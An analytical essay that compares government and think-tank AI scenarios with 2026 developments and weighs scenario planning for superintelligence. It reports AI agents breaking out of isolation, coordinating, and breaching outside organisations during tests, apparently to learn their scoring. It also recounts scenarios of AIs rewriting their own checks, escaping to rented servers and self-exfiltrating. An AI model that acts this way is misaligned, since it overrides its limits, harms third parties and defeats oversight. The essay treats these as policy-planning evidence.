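In 2025, cheap open models came out of China while closed American models progressed rapidly. The first edition had no scenario like that. All five of its scenarios scored either 1 or 5 on open access, so either a few companies controlled AI or nearly anyone could get the best systems. In the second edition, two scenarios score 3.

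### How far the ground moved

The clearest measure of the change between the editions is METR's time horizon. METR times skilled people on software tasks that take from seconds to many hours, then gives the same tasks to an AI system. Success rates usually fall as tasks get longer. METR fits a curve to the results, and the time horizon is the task length at which the system succeeds half the time. An AI system with a 12-hour horizon completes about half of the tasks that would take a person 12 hours, which is different from the time the AI itself spends working.

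The UK Government reports that the horizon rose from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026, which means it doubled roughly every three months. But the evidence annex in the same edition gives a doubling time of about seven months, which would have raised the horizon to only about 40 minutes over the same period. The slower figure comes from 2025 research that looked back over several years. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives a doubling time of 89 days since 2024. A department that extended the seven-month trend would be planning for much slower progress than METR had recently measured.

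METR's time horizon is based on a 50% success rate, which few organisations would accept for important work. The UK Government also warns that results on software tasks are weak evidence of how AI will perform on messier work or how quickly firms will adopt it. METR is also running out of long tasks. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), it calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable, and its estimate for one model was already "at least" 16 hours. The time horizon therefore can't show whether progress has sped up or slowed since the spring of 2026.

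The lowest of the OECD's four scenarios, Progress Stalls, is already out of date. It allowed for a time horizon of four hours by 2030, but the measured horizon reached 12 hours in February 2026, the month the OECD paper came out. In Progress Continues, the horizon doubles every seven months, so it would have grown from two hours in October 2025 to about three by February. The accelerating scenario would have put it only slightly higher. The measured horizon was therefore above the paths of all four scenarios.

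Part of the difference comes from a change in METR's tests. Under the new version, GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, had a horizon of about 3.6 hours. If that horizon had doubled every seven months, it would have reached about 6.5 hours by February, still well short of 12. The set may still contain the result for 2030, because fast progress could slow down, but its lowest figure can be right only if AI gets worse.

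The slowest British scenario could also be overtaken by events, at least for software. In the 2026 edition that scenario, Slow Burn, has AI completing programming tasks that would take an experienced person days, and a time horizon of sixteen hours is equivalent to two working days. However, the AI in Slow Burn is still much more reliable than AI in 2026 and much better at learning from experience, which the time horizon doesn't measure.

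### What all five British futures assume

Anything that all the scenarios in a set share is a forecast, intended or not. In the two slower British scenarios, progress slows only after 2028, and Take-Off starts in 2029. So no scenario in the set has progress stalling in 2026 or 2027, or AI taking off before 2029. The UK Government says that its scenarios aren't predictions, but it also lists as a key finding that "AI capabilities will continue to increase".

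This makes the set less useful for early warning. A department that tracks AI's abilities to tell which future is coming may see little difference between the five scenarios until about 2028. It could learn more by tracking the other uncertainties, such as whether firms use AI to replace workers or whether countries agree on safety standards.

Users can also narrow the range themselves. The Department of Health and Social Care adapted the scenarios for its own planning and assumed from the start that AI would be highly capable. It kept Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off and dropped the two slower futures. It reasoned that the important question for health and care is how well the country uses advanced AI, not whether advanced AI will exist. That is a reasonable way to focus an exercise, but if progress does slow after 2028, the department will have dropped the part of the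 British set that contained what happened.

### The Centre for Future Generations and the events of 2026

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) dated many of the events in its five scenarios, so readers can already compare them with 2026. In Plateau, progress has flattened and investment has dried up by late 2026. With less than three months of the year left, this looks wrong. In Epoch AI's data from September 2026, its index of AI capabilities is still rising by about 14 points a year, as it has since September 2024. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend about $725 billion on equipment and buildings in 2026, up 77%, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (2026).

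Plateau was right that coding agents would be routine in software teams by mid-2026. But all five scenarios have AI doing a lot of the programming by about the end of that year, so this counts in favour of the whole set and doesn't favour Plateau over the other four.

Take-off best matches what AI companies report about their own research. In that scenario, coding agents improve sharply in February 2026, and by the middle of the year people supervise teams of AI systems that test ideas by themselves. Anthropic said in September that its Claude models led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. Those figures come from ratings made by Anthropic's own models, so they are weak evidence. In CFG's scenario, AI-led research also makes overall progress 1.5 times as fast by mid-2026, whereas Epoch AI's index shows a steady rise. So far, the scenario seems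 more accurate about how companies use AI than about how much faster they improve it.

The Diplomacy scenario is closer to how people reacted. In late 2027 of the scenario, a company discloses that copies of its AI agent have escaped to rented servers and stolen about $140,000. The American president asks companies to pause deployment, and America and China set up a hotline. Parts of this happened more than a year early. The Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...* that OpenAI paused training of its latest models in September 2026 after incidents with its agents. America and China agreed to a channel for AI incidents the same month, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. But President Trump didn't ask for a pause, and vowed never to "stifle" AI.

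In the scenario Arms Race, an American model finds unknown flaws in widely used software in mid-2026, and the president starts a secret project with the leading companies. OpenAI did class GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the "Critical" level of cyber risk in September 2026. Nobody outside government can check whether there is a secret project, so that part can't be used to grade the scenario.

### The break-ins that no path described

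In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack, and they seem mainly to have been trying to find out how the test was scored. Anthropic disclosed the same month that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*.

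None of CFG's five scenarios has agents breaking into outside systems during a test in 2026. Diplomacy comes close, since in it an AI rewrites the test that checks its answer, and a model nearly copies itself out of a company that year. But CFG didn't combine these two behaviors into an AI that attacks someone else's computers to learn how its test works.

A 2023 scenario from the UK Government Office for Science also came close to what happened in July 2026. In Unpredictable Advanced AI, agents hijack data and computing power to finish their tasks, whatever the damage to others. But the office set this in the late 2020s and blamed open-source developers with few safeguards, whereas the agents in July 2026 belonged to a leading company that was trying to measure how dangerous they were. In June 2026, officials had merged Unpredictable Advanced AI into another scenario, Take-Off. They kept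 runaway agents that coordinate in huge numbers, but mainly in Open Frontier, a scenario in which the best open models are nearly as good as closed ones.

Both groups had therefore imagined the behaviour but not where it would happen. The reporting duty treats safety tests as a source of information about danger, so it has no rule about how securely developers must run them. A minister who had considered all ten British scenarios and all five of CFG's might still have left out such a rule.

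### "Scenarios are not predictions"

Planners can reply that scenarios aren't meant to be graded this way. The UK Government says that no single scenario will describe the real future perfectly, and that its scenarios exist to test policies. This is a good defence of an individual scenario, since a plan can help even when the scenario gets its details wrong.

It would also be unfair to fault the British sets for missing the effects of new action by the British government, which they leave out. If ministers read about mass unemployment and prevent it, the result may fall outside the range because the scenarios worked. But British policy has little effect on how capable the leading American systems become, so people can fairly check the sets against those systems' actual capabilities.

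The defence goes too far when planners add that the real future will contain elements of every scenario. One could describe almost any future by combining parts of five long stories. CFG describes hundreds of events across ten endings, so anyone who looks for matches after the fact, as in the comparison above, will find some.

Planners could reduce this problem by having someone who hasn't read the scenarios list the 20 most important AI developments of the year. A second person would then count how many of those developments appear in at least one scenario, and how many of the scenarios' own events for that year took place. Suppose one set contains 14 of the 20 developments, and 30 of its 60 dated events happened. Another contains 16 of the 20, but only 40 of its 400 events happened. The second set covers slightly more of what occurred, but nine-tenths of what its readers prepared for didn't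 happen that year.

The developments missing from every scenario are the most useful result, because planners can add them to the next edition. Planners can also use them sooner as shocks, which the UK Government suggests testing plans against alongside scenarios. One of its example shocks is that agreed safety checks might fail because nobody can test a general system in every use. After July 2026, officials could add the possibility that the check itself causes an accident.

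## Whether the method carries over to superintelligence

Planners developed the method for oil markets, companies and national economies. People disagree about whether it still works for superintelligence, where the most important actor in a scenario may be a machine that thinks better than the people writing the scenario.

The case for using scenarios is that superintelligence has no precedent and nobody agrees on the odds, so it fits the definition of deep uncertainty better than anything Shell faced. Sarma and colleagues cite an analysis of 95 predictions about when advanced AI would arrive, which found that experts' predictions looked much like those of non-experts and like earlier predictions that had already failed.

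Fast growth also makes any single forecast fragile. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) estimate the growth of "effective compute", computing power adjusted for better algorithms. They multiply annual growth factors of 1.5 from better chips, 2.5 from more investment and 3 from more efficient algorithms, and round the result down to ten. At that rate, effective compute grows by a factor of 10 billion in a decade. If the true annual factor were five, it would grow by a factor of about 10 million, so a twofold error in the annual rate becomes an error of about 1,000-fold after ten years. Genewein and colleagues conclude that a median prediction may not help decision-makers much, and they recommend keeping several quantitative models and revising them often.

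The case against carrying the method over is that planners designed it for fairly slow changes among human actors. Wack's team could work out what Iran and Saudi Arabia would want because people understand the interests of governments. Managers also had time to learn, since Shell replaced its global scenarios about every three years. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, it grows a thousandfold in that time.

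### Futures with superintelligence

Genewein and colleagues define superintelligence as a system that would reliably beat tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spent ten years on one problem with the technology of 2010, and would finish perhaps ten times sooner. Writers who describe futures with such a system disagree mainly about how fast it arrives, how many powers have one, how hard alignment is, and who ends up in control.

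Writers disagree about what counts as a fast takeoff. According to Sarma and colleagues, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) calls a takeoff slow if it lasts decades or centuries, moderate if it lasts months or years, and fast if it lasts minutes to days. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano defines takeoff speed by economic growth instead. In his slow takeoff, output doubles over a four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, so even this slow takeoff would be far faster than the world economy has ever grown. Other researchers expect shortages of hardware, data or ideas to delay superintelligence until a decade or more after AI can automate all research.

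Bostrom also asks whether the result would be a "singleton", his term for a world with a single highest decision-maker, or a "multipolar" world with several competing powers. The answer depends partly on the speed of takeoff. If the leading project is six months ahead of its closest rival, a two-week takeoff would end before the rival's began, but in a ten-year takeoff the leader would be only a twentieth of the way through when the rival started. If planners used speed and number of powers as the two axes of a grid, they would therefore struggle to explain the cell with a fast takeoff and many powers, unless somebody had stolen or shared the leading system.

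In *Life 3.0* (2017), the physicist Max Tegmark describes twelve possible outcomes, concentrating on who holds control. He sorts them by whether people live alongside superintelligence, prevent it or die out. *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) summarises each outcome in about a line.

| Result | Outcomes |
|---|---|
| People and superintelligence coexist | Libertarian utopia (property rights keep the peace); benevolent dictator (AI enforces strict rules that most people welcome); protector god (AI helps while hiding its influence); enslaved god (people confine the AI and use it); zookeeper (AI keeps some people, who feel like zoo animals) |
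| Something prevents superintelligence | Gatekeeper (one AI stops anybody from building another superintelligence); egalitarian utopia (people share everything and have little reason to build one); 1984 (a surveillance state bans the research); reversion (people give up advanced technology) |
| Humanity dies out | Conquerors (AI gets rid of people); descendants (people accept AI as their successor); self-destruction (people destroy themselves first) |

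The list is useful because it separates alignment from politics. In the enslaved god outcome, the AI does what its controllers want, and everyone else depends on what kind of people those controllers are. But most of the twelve outcomes come with little explanation of how the world reached them, so a minister couldn't choose a signpost for "zookeeper". *Five Worlds of AI*, by Aaronson and Barak, leaves a similar gap. In its world Singularia, AI improves itself without needing human data or hardware and treats people with great kindness, "whether by careful design or just as a byproduct" of its human origins. A government that wanted this future would most need to know which of those two explanations for the kindness was correct.

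Governments' own scenarios cover little of what might follow the arrival of superintelligence. The British, OECD and Canadian scenarios all end in 2030. Only one of the five newer British scenarios, Take-Off, has AI that outperforms experts at nearly everything. But three of Canada's five scenarios include superintelligence, and Cass-Beggs and da Mota urge governments to deal with the most challenging ones immediately. Stopping at 2030 keeps a scenario close to present evidence, but it means a department can stress-test a policy up to the arrival of superintelligence and learn nothing about how it would fare in the years afterwards.

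### Can planners write about a mind that outthinks them?

In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), Vinge predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly after. He argued that existing models of the world would stop working at that point. If he was right, a scenario set after superintelligence only describes what a person would do with a faster computer. Vinge presented three scenarios for the future in a 2007 talk, *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen?* As the title suggests, however, he chose futures he thought people could still imagine.

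One reply is that people can often predict a result without predicting the steps that lead to it. A beginner playing a chess grandmaster can't say which moves will beat him, but he can be fairly sure he will lose, and he can decide beforehand not to bet his savings on the game. Similarly, a government can decide not to let a misaligned superintelligence run the power grid without knowing how it would take control.

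Genewein and colleagues add that superintelligence would be neither all-knowing nor all-powerful, and they warn against assuming that it could certainly cure ageing or rearrange matter at will. Physics and the theory of computation limit what any system can do. Researchers have described an ideal learner, called AIXI, which no real computer could run but which sets an upper limit on how much any mind can learn from a given amount of data. A superintelligence might therefore still have to run experiments and build factories, and planners could watch for both.

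The known laws of physics help planners less than they might hope, because a system could obey all of them and still do things that nobody expected. Vinge's objection also applies fully to Wack's method of reasoning from each actor's interests, because nobody knows what goals a misaligned AI would have. It seems reasonable to trust scenarios about how people build superintelligence and whom they let control it, and to treat accounts of what the system does afterwards as illustrations. A policy isn't robust if it would work only if the AI attacked in the way the scenario describes.

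### Outcomes that nobody can undo

Planners who use signposts expect to make mistakes and correct them. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone explain why this might fail for advanced AI. They call a change "practically irreversible" if no group could reverse it, even with all the will, knowledge and resources available by then. Electricity is an example, since getting rid of it would probably cause a catastrophic loss of life. They also discuss "lock-in", in which a technology becomes so widespread that people can hardly switch to another. The standard keyboard layout, patented in 1878, is a harmless case. Human extinction or a permanent dictatorship would be far worse, and a signpost that appeared only after the dictator had taken power would come too late for planners to correct their mistake.

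The best reply is to treat irreversible decisions differently from ordinary ones. Suppose the country's open-model fund is ready to release a model that has a 10% chance of being unsafe. Releasing it would do 10 units of good if it is safe and 100 units of harm if it isn't. Another year of tests would cost 2 units and catch 80% of unsafe models.

| Choice | If nobody can recall the model | If the fund can recall it, so harm is only 10 |
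|---|---|---|
| Release now | 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −1 | 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 8 |
| Test first, release if it passes | 0.9 × 10 − 0.02 × 100 − 2 = 5 | 0.9 × 10 − 0.02 × 10 − 2 = 6.8 |

The fund should release a recallable model immediately and learn from what happens, but it should first test an open model, which it can't recall. Even when mistakes are permanent, it is possible to learn before making the decision. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) apply a similar principle to American policy in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. They want the United States to avoid strategic disaster whatever course AGI takes, and to keep as many long-term options open as it can.

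Delay can also have irreversible effects. A government that waits may lose a lead it can't regain, or let people die of diseases that AI would have cured. The rule "choose the option you can undo" doesn't help when every option permanently rules out something important.

### Choices that scenario sets hold fixed

Shell had no control over whether Saudi Arabia would raise its prices, so its planners were right to treat the decision as an outside force. But a few companies and governments partly choose how fast AI progresses. The OECD's scenarios nevertheless describe progress as speeding up or slowing down regardless of what the reader does, and both British sets of scenarios leave out new British policy. An American official who read "fast takeoff" as something outside the government's control might prepare for it without asking whether America should allow it.

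Convergence Analysis points out that some actors can influence features of the world that others must take as given. Takeoff speed is outside the control of the mid-sized country in the earlier examples, so an ordinary exploratory scenario suits it. Planners for the US Congress or a leading AI company would need strategic scenarios, which vary the user's own actions. They could also write normative scenarios like Plan A, or run a crisis game in which players make the choices.

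This answers most of the objection but makes planning more complicated. Combining four futures with three possible American policies and three Chinese ones would produce 36 scenarios. Planners would also have to guess how each government would react to the other, and governments might change their behaviour because they had read the scenarios.

### How much warning a signpost gives

A signpost is useful only if it appears early enough for people to notice it, decide what to do and do it before the event it signals. The time between the signpost and the event is its lead time.

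The European Union's AI Act took more than three years to pass, according to the Centre for Future Generations' *‘Business-as-Usual’ AI future is Impossible, Warns New Scenario Analysis* (2025). If some measure of AI's abilities doubles every four months, it doubles nine times in three years, a 512-fold (2^9) increase. The result depends heavily on the doubling time. The table compares four months with METR's long-run figure of seven months and its figure of 89 days since 2024.

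| Doubling time | Doublings in three years | Growth in three years |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 5.1 | 35 times |
| 4 months | 9 | 512 times |
| 89 days | 12.3 | About 5,000 times |

Suppose a government wants a law in force before AI can complete software projects that take a person a year of full-time work, or about 2,000 hours. If the law takes three years to pass and the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every four months, that length will double nine times, growing 512-fold, before the law passes. The government therefore has to start when AI can complete tasks that take a person about four hours (2,000 ÷ 512). METR's measured time horizon passed four hours between August 2025 and February 2026. If the trend holds, a government that saw no reason to act when AI could do half a day's work has already missed the signpost.

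The government can wait longer if parliament passes the law early and lets a minister decide when to use it. If the minister needs four months to act, the government can wait until AI completes tasks of about 1,000 hours, which would be much better evidence that the law is necessary. But METR's present tasks are far too short to measure that, so somebody would have to build a harder test first. A time horizon is also only a rough guide to danger, since a system could be dangerous long before it could do a year's work, or still be harmless afterwards.

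Governments sometimes move much faster than the AI Act suggests. The British parliament passed the Coronavirus Act 2020 in less than a week, partly because officials had already drafted a bill for pandemic flu after a 2016 exercise showed that one was needed. This supports using scenarios and games for superintelligence, since their most useful product may be a draft law prepared in advance.

Preparation of this kind would not help in Bostrom's fast takeoff, where only defences already in place could matter. A moderate takeoff would leave time to use powers that parliament had already granted, and a slow one would leave time to pass ordinary laws. Sarma and colleagues accept that watching and updating may be unrealistic on the shortest timelines, because the most important decisions may come before the evidence. They conclude that governments should prepare for several scenarios now, but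 admit that much of what they recommend might not be ready in time.

### Threat models and theories of victory

The stress test rated policies from good to harmful in each story but did not specify exactly what they had to achieve. For risks on the scale of superintelligence, Convergence Analysis proposes two more definite standards: a threat model, which describes a catastrophe and the immediate path to it, and a theory of victory, which describes how the world avoids one. Planners can then check whether a strategy would block the path to catastrophe or make the theory of victory more likely to come true in each scenario.

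Convergence Analysis cites a classification of threat models by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues:

- **Malicious use.** Someone deliberately uses AI to cause a catastrophe.
- **AI race.** Competition pushes companies or countries to take risks that none of them would choose alone.
- **Organisational risks.** A developer causes an accident.
- **Rogue AI.** A system pursues goals of its own and escapes control.

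A strategy that reduces one risk can increase another. The open-model fund would reduce the power of a few large companies, but it would also make malicious use easier. Convergence Analysis notes that many discussions consider only rogue AI. A planner who did this might recommend handing all AI development to a single government without considering what that government would do with it.

Threat models are also hard to rank by severity. A massive cyberattack wouldn't end humanity, but it could leave governments too weak to handle something worse, or it could be a "warning shot" that persuades them to act. AI might also help people deal with other dangers, so the strategy that most reduces the risk from AI may not be the safest overall.

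Convergence Analysis thinks theories of victory may be more useful, since it is easier to plan to reach one outcome than to avoid many. It suggests that a good theory should be plausible, guide people's actions, and be sustainable. The last condition rules out settling for a low but constant risk. If the chance of an existential catastrophe were 1% a year, the chance over a century would be 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. If the annual risk started at 1% and halved every ten years, the cumulative chance would never exceed about 18%.

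Some theories of victory work only in certain scenarios. For example, one that relies on alignment being easy fails in Losing Control. Convergence Analysis suggests strong international regulation as a goal people could work towards in many scenarios. Sarma and colleagues prefer investing in institutions, because those investments keep their value even if a new kind of AI replaces the present one. They list technical expertise in government, the ability to evaluate AI systems, ways of tracking trends, and forums where countries can coordinate. In *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) argue that any good outcome requires that people keep meaningful agency alongside AI, and that the world's security arrangements stay stable enough for them to work out how.

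The Federation of American Scientists (2026) brought two members of Congress together with security and AI experts in January to discuss warning signs of AGI and "no-regrets" actions the government could take.

These recommendations mostly share the view that governments need to know what AI can do, but they differ more on slowing it down. Frelinger and Mueller say their strategy isn't meant to restrict the pace of progress, whereas strong regulation might have to. The measures that hold up in every scenario may therefore be the least demanding ones, and a set of such precautions could do well in a stress test and still fail to address the worst threat models.

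### AI as normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that planning should centre on superintelligence. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they expect AI to be as important as electricity or the internet, which they also call normal technologies. By "normal" they mean that people and institutions would shape how AI spreads, over decades, and would stay in control of it.

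"AI as Normal Technology" begins by distinguishing between inventing a method, turning it into a product and getting people to change how they work. Factories gained little from electric motors until their owners had redesigned the buildings around the motors, which took about forty years. Hospitals and courts have good reasons to be even slower to adopt a technology that sometimes fails. Releasing a better model every few months doesn't make it faster to retrain nurses or rewrite liability law.

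Sarma and colleagues find the evidence on this point mixed. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months, but a study of Danish workers found almost no effect on the labour market up to early 2024. In a trial by METR, experienced programmers took 19% longer when they used the AI tools of early 2025, although they believed the tools had made them 20% faster. Those tools are now well out of date, but the programmers' mistake is still a reason to be careful with companies' own reports of how much AI helps them.

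Narayanan and Kapoor also question the idea of superintelligence itself. They distinguish intelligence from power, which they define as the ability to change one's surroundings. People today aren't much cleverer than their ancestors of a few thousand years ago, but are far more powerful because of better tools and institutions, and AI will be another such tool. A very clever system with no access to bank accounts, factories or weapons would have little power. Engineers already use audits, monitoring, emergency stops and restricted permissions to limit what unreliable components can do, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect many jobs to consist of controlling AI in these ways.

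"AI as Normal Technology" makes the testable prediction that AI won't do much better than trained people, especially teams, at forecasting political events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. An AI system has since won the Metaculus Cup, which counts somewhat against the prediction about forecasting, though winning one season's contest is weaker evidence than regularly beating good teams would be.

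"AI as Normal Technology" treats superintelligence as one contested possibility and argues that nobody can reliably estimate its probability. Drastic measures against it could do real damage if AI turns out to be a normal technology. Restricting advanced AI to a few licensed companies would concentrate power in them, and a single leak could defeat the policy. The paper prefers resilience, which means making society better able to withstand and recover from harm, whatever the cause. For example, a government that fears AI-designed pathogens can require laboratories that make DNA to screen their orders, which helps whether the design came from an open model, a stolen one or a human biologist.

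Sarma and colleagues describe drawbacks of preparing too much. Compliance costs favour large companies over small ones, and nobody can count the inventions that researchers never pursued. The argument that catastrophe is worse than wasted money can also justify almost any amount of spending on safety.

The most serious objection is that slow adoption doesn't protect against what happens inside an AI company. A developer could automate its own research without waiting for hospitals to change their procedures. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 during an internal test, before any customer was involved. People who expect fast adoption also argue that very capable AI might solve its own adoption problems by learning on the job, which electric motors couldn't do.

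Resilience measures, such as patched software and paper records in hospitals, work without a signpost. Given the lead-time calculation, this makes them some of the few measures that could help in a fast takeoff. They might be far too weak against a superintelligence, but they would be useful to a government in nearly every other future.

### What would divide the two sides

The AI Futures Project, by contrast, expects automated research to lead quickly to superintelligence, in what it calls an "intelligence explosion". Yet in November 2025 members of the two groups published a joint essay, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. They agreed that alignment is unsolved and that AI shouldn't make important decisions or control critical systems. They supported transparency, auditing and reporting by AI companies, and wanted governments to build the capacity to track the industry.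 They also agreed that a secret intelligence explosion would be bad and that governments should watch for one.

A minister could adopt all of this without deciding who is right. The two sides disagree much more about delaying superintelligence by international agreement, as in Plan A, and about restricting who may have advanced models. The government would need evidence that favours one view over the other to make those decisions.

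| What to observe | Would favour Narayanan and Kapoor | Would favour the AI Futures Project |
|---|---|---|
| AI does most of the work at a leading AI company | Its models improve at about the same rate as before | Its models improve several times faster |
| Capable AI agents become cheap | Firms take many years to reorganise around them | Firms quickly hand over whole jobs |
| Developers restrict what their systems can access | The restrictions keep working as systems improve | More capable systems get around them |

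The observation about research is probably the most important, but it is easy to misread. Sarma and colleagues warn that a rising share of automated research doesn't by itself mean faster progress, because companies may need more automation just to keep up the present pace. The evidence so far is mixed. Anthropic reports much more automated research, but Epoch AI's index shows no matching acceleration.

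Sarma and colleagues suggest that companies could share their internal records through a trusted consortium. Both sides of the dispute have reason to want the records shared this way. If research starts to accelerate, a government that has to request the data first will lose some of its short lead time.
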